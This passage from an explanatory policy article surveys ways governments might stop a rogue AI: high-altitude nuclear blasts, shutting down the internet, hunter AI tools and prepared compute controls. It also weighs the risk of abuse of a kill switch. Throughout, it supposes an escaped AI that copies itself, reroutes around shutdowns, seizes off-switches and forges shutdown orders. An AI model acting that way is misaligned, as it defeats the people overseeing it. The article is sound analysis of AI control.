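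Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than 75% of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. The AI might also recover from backups or shielded machines while people had no electricity, computers or telephones to fight it with. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable, and that cutting the power to particular data centres would be better if people know which ones to target.

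### Turning off the internet

The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI's copies from spreading and coordinating. One way to do this is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine are headquartered in the United States, so Vermeer considers this the more tractable option. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would not fail until about a day later. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since names exist mainly for people's convenience.

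The largest network companies could instead stop telling other networks how to reach them, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes through machines it controlled. Physically disconnecting networks would be even harder, because the world has more than 1,500 exchange points where networks connect and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

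All these methods would interrupt banking, emergency services and the control of power and water systems, and none would delete any copies of the AI. People would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise that work without the internet.

### Sending one AI after another

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines and use up processing power to deny it to the rogue AI, but this would also take it from hospitals and banks. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and remove them.

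Both tools would have to break into machines about as well as the rogue AI does. The hunter would also have to be independent enough to outwit the rogue AI yet stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that no system can be both. But governments could give the hunter whole data centres, a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to scavenge for compute. An off-switch would let people remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it first. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

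Vermeer suggests combining several methods, starting with the AI tools and leaving the nuclear option until last. The order matters because a hunter can't reach machines across a disconnected network. He concludes that existing tools may not work and that prevention is therefore essential. He deliberately left out local measures and those needing foreign cooperation, and he thinks that planning with other countries in advance could make better responses possible.

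### Building the power to halt AI beforehand

Barnett and colleagues go further, concluding that governments should build the ability to halt AI activity before they need it. Shutting down a rogue AI that is confined to data centres is fairly simple technically, provided that authorities know where the data centres are and can give orders there. They aren't sure that any method would work on an AI that has spread to personal computers. They also propose circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that one failing system doesn't bring down the next.

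In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI without noticing. Running a model takes far fewer GPUs than training it, so governments have to watch much smaller clusters once a dangerous model exists. Training also leaves many copies of the model on many chips, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival country that all of them have been deleted. Barnett classes the release of an autonomous model as almost impossible to reverse.

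He therefore wants governments to prepare a system that could ban training above a set amount of compute. The system would bring all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and let rival countries verify each other's compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. For now, he recommends cheaper steps, including locating existing chips and steering small buyers towards using cloud services rather than buying chips.

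Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and takes this as a reason to act early. But this argument would apply equally well in any year, whatever the evidence. It is fairly persuasive for preparations that cost little and don't interfere with AI development, but much weaker for restrictions on research, which would sacrifice a lot for little benefit if the danger turned out to be remote.

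### Who else could use the switch?

Critics have already objected to giving a government this power. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026) suggests that the AI Kill Switch Act would let officials shut down AI "on a whim", which is an overstatement because the bill lists triggering events. But the homeland security secretary would decide whether to act after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and all three serve the same president. An administration could describe an embarrassing error by a critic's AI system as a loss of control to justify shutting it down.

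The FBI needed a judge's approval for each PlugX warrant, and the warrants expired. A shutdown order could have similar limits. It could take effect at once but expire after a few days unless a court extended it. This would make abuse harder without delaying the response to a real emergency.

A worldwide halt would require much more power than that. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand governments' authority, but argue that waiting would require even more intrusive ones. They also list concentration of power among the dangers a halt should prevent. A government that could stop everyone else's AI while exempting its own would hold such concentrated power, so inspections would have to include its military data centres, which states are least willing to open.

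The preparations could help the AI too. A register of every large GPU cluster would show it where to find compute, and the list of vulnerable infrastructure that the RAND participants wanted would be just as useful to an attacker. An AI could also forge shutdown orders. A data centre manager who gets an urgent call from Washington would have to decide whether it is real, when the AI may control the phone network and can probably imitate a voice.

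Switches that staff operate by hand at each site avoid the main dangers of a remote off-switch, but they make a shutdown slower. Stopping an AI in 40 data centres would take 40 separate phone calls, and each caller would need a way to prove their identity, such as a code that both sides keep on paper. Cloud companies could rehearse these calls now, which would help them find problems such as outdated phone numbers.
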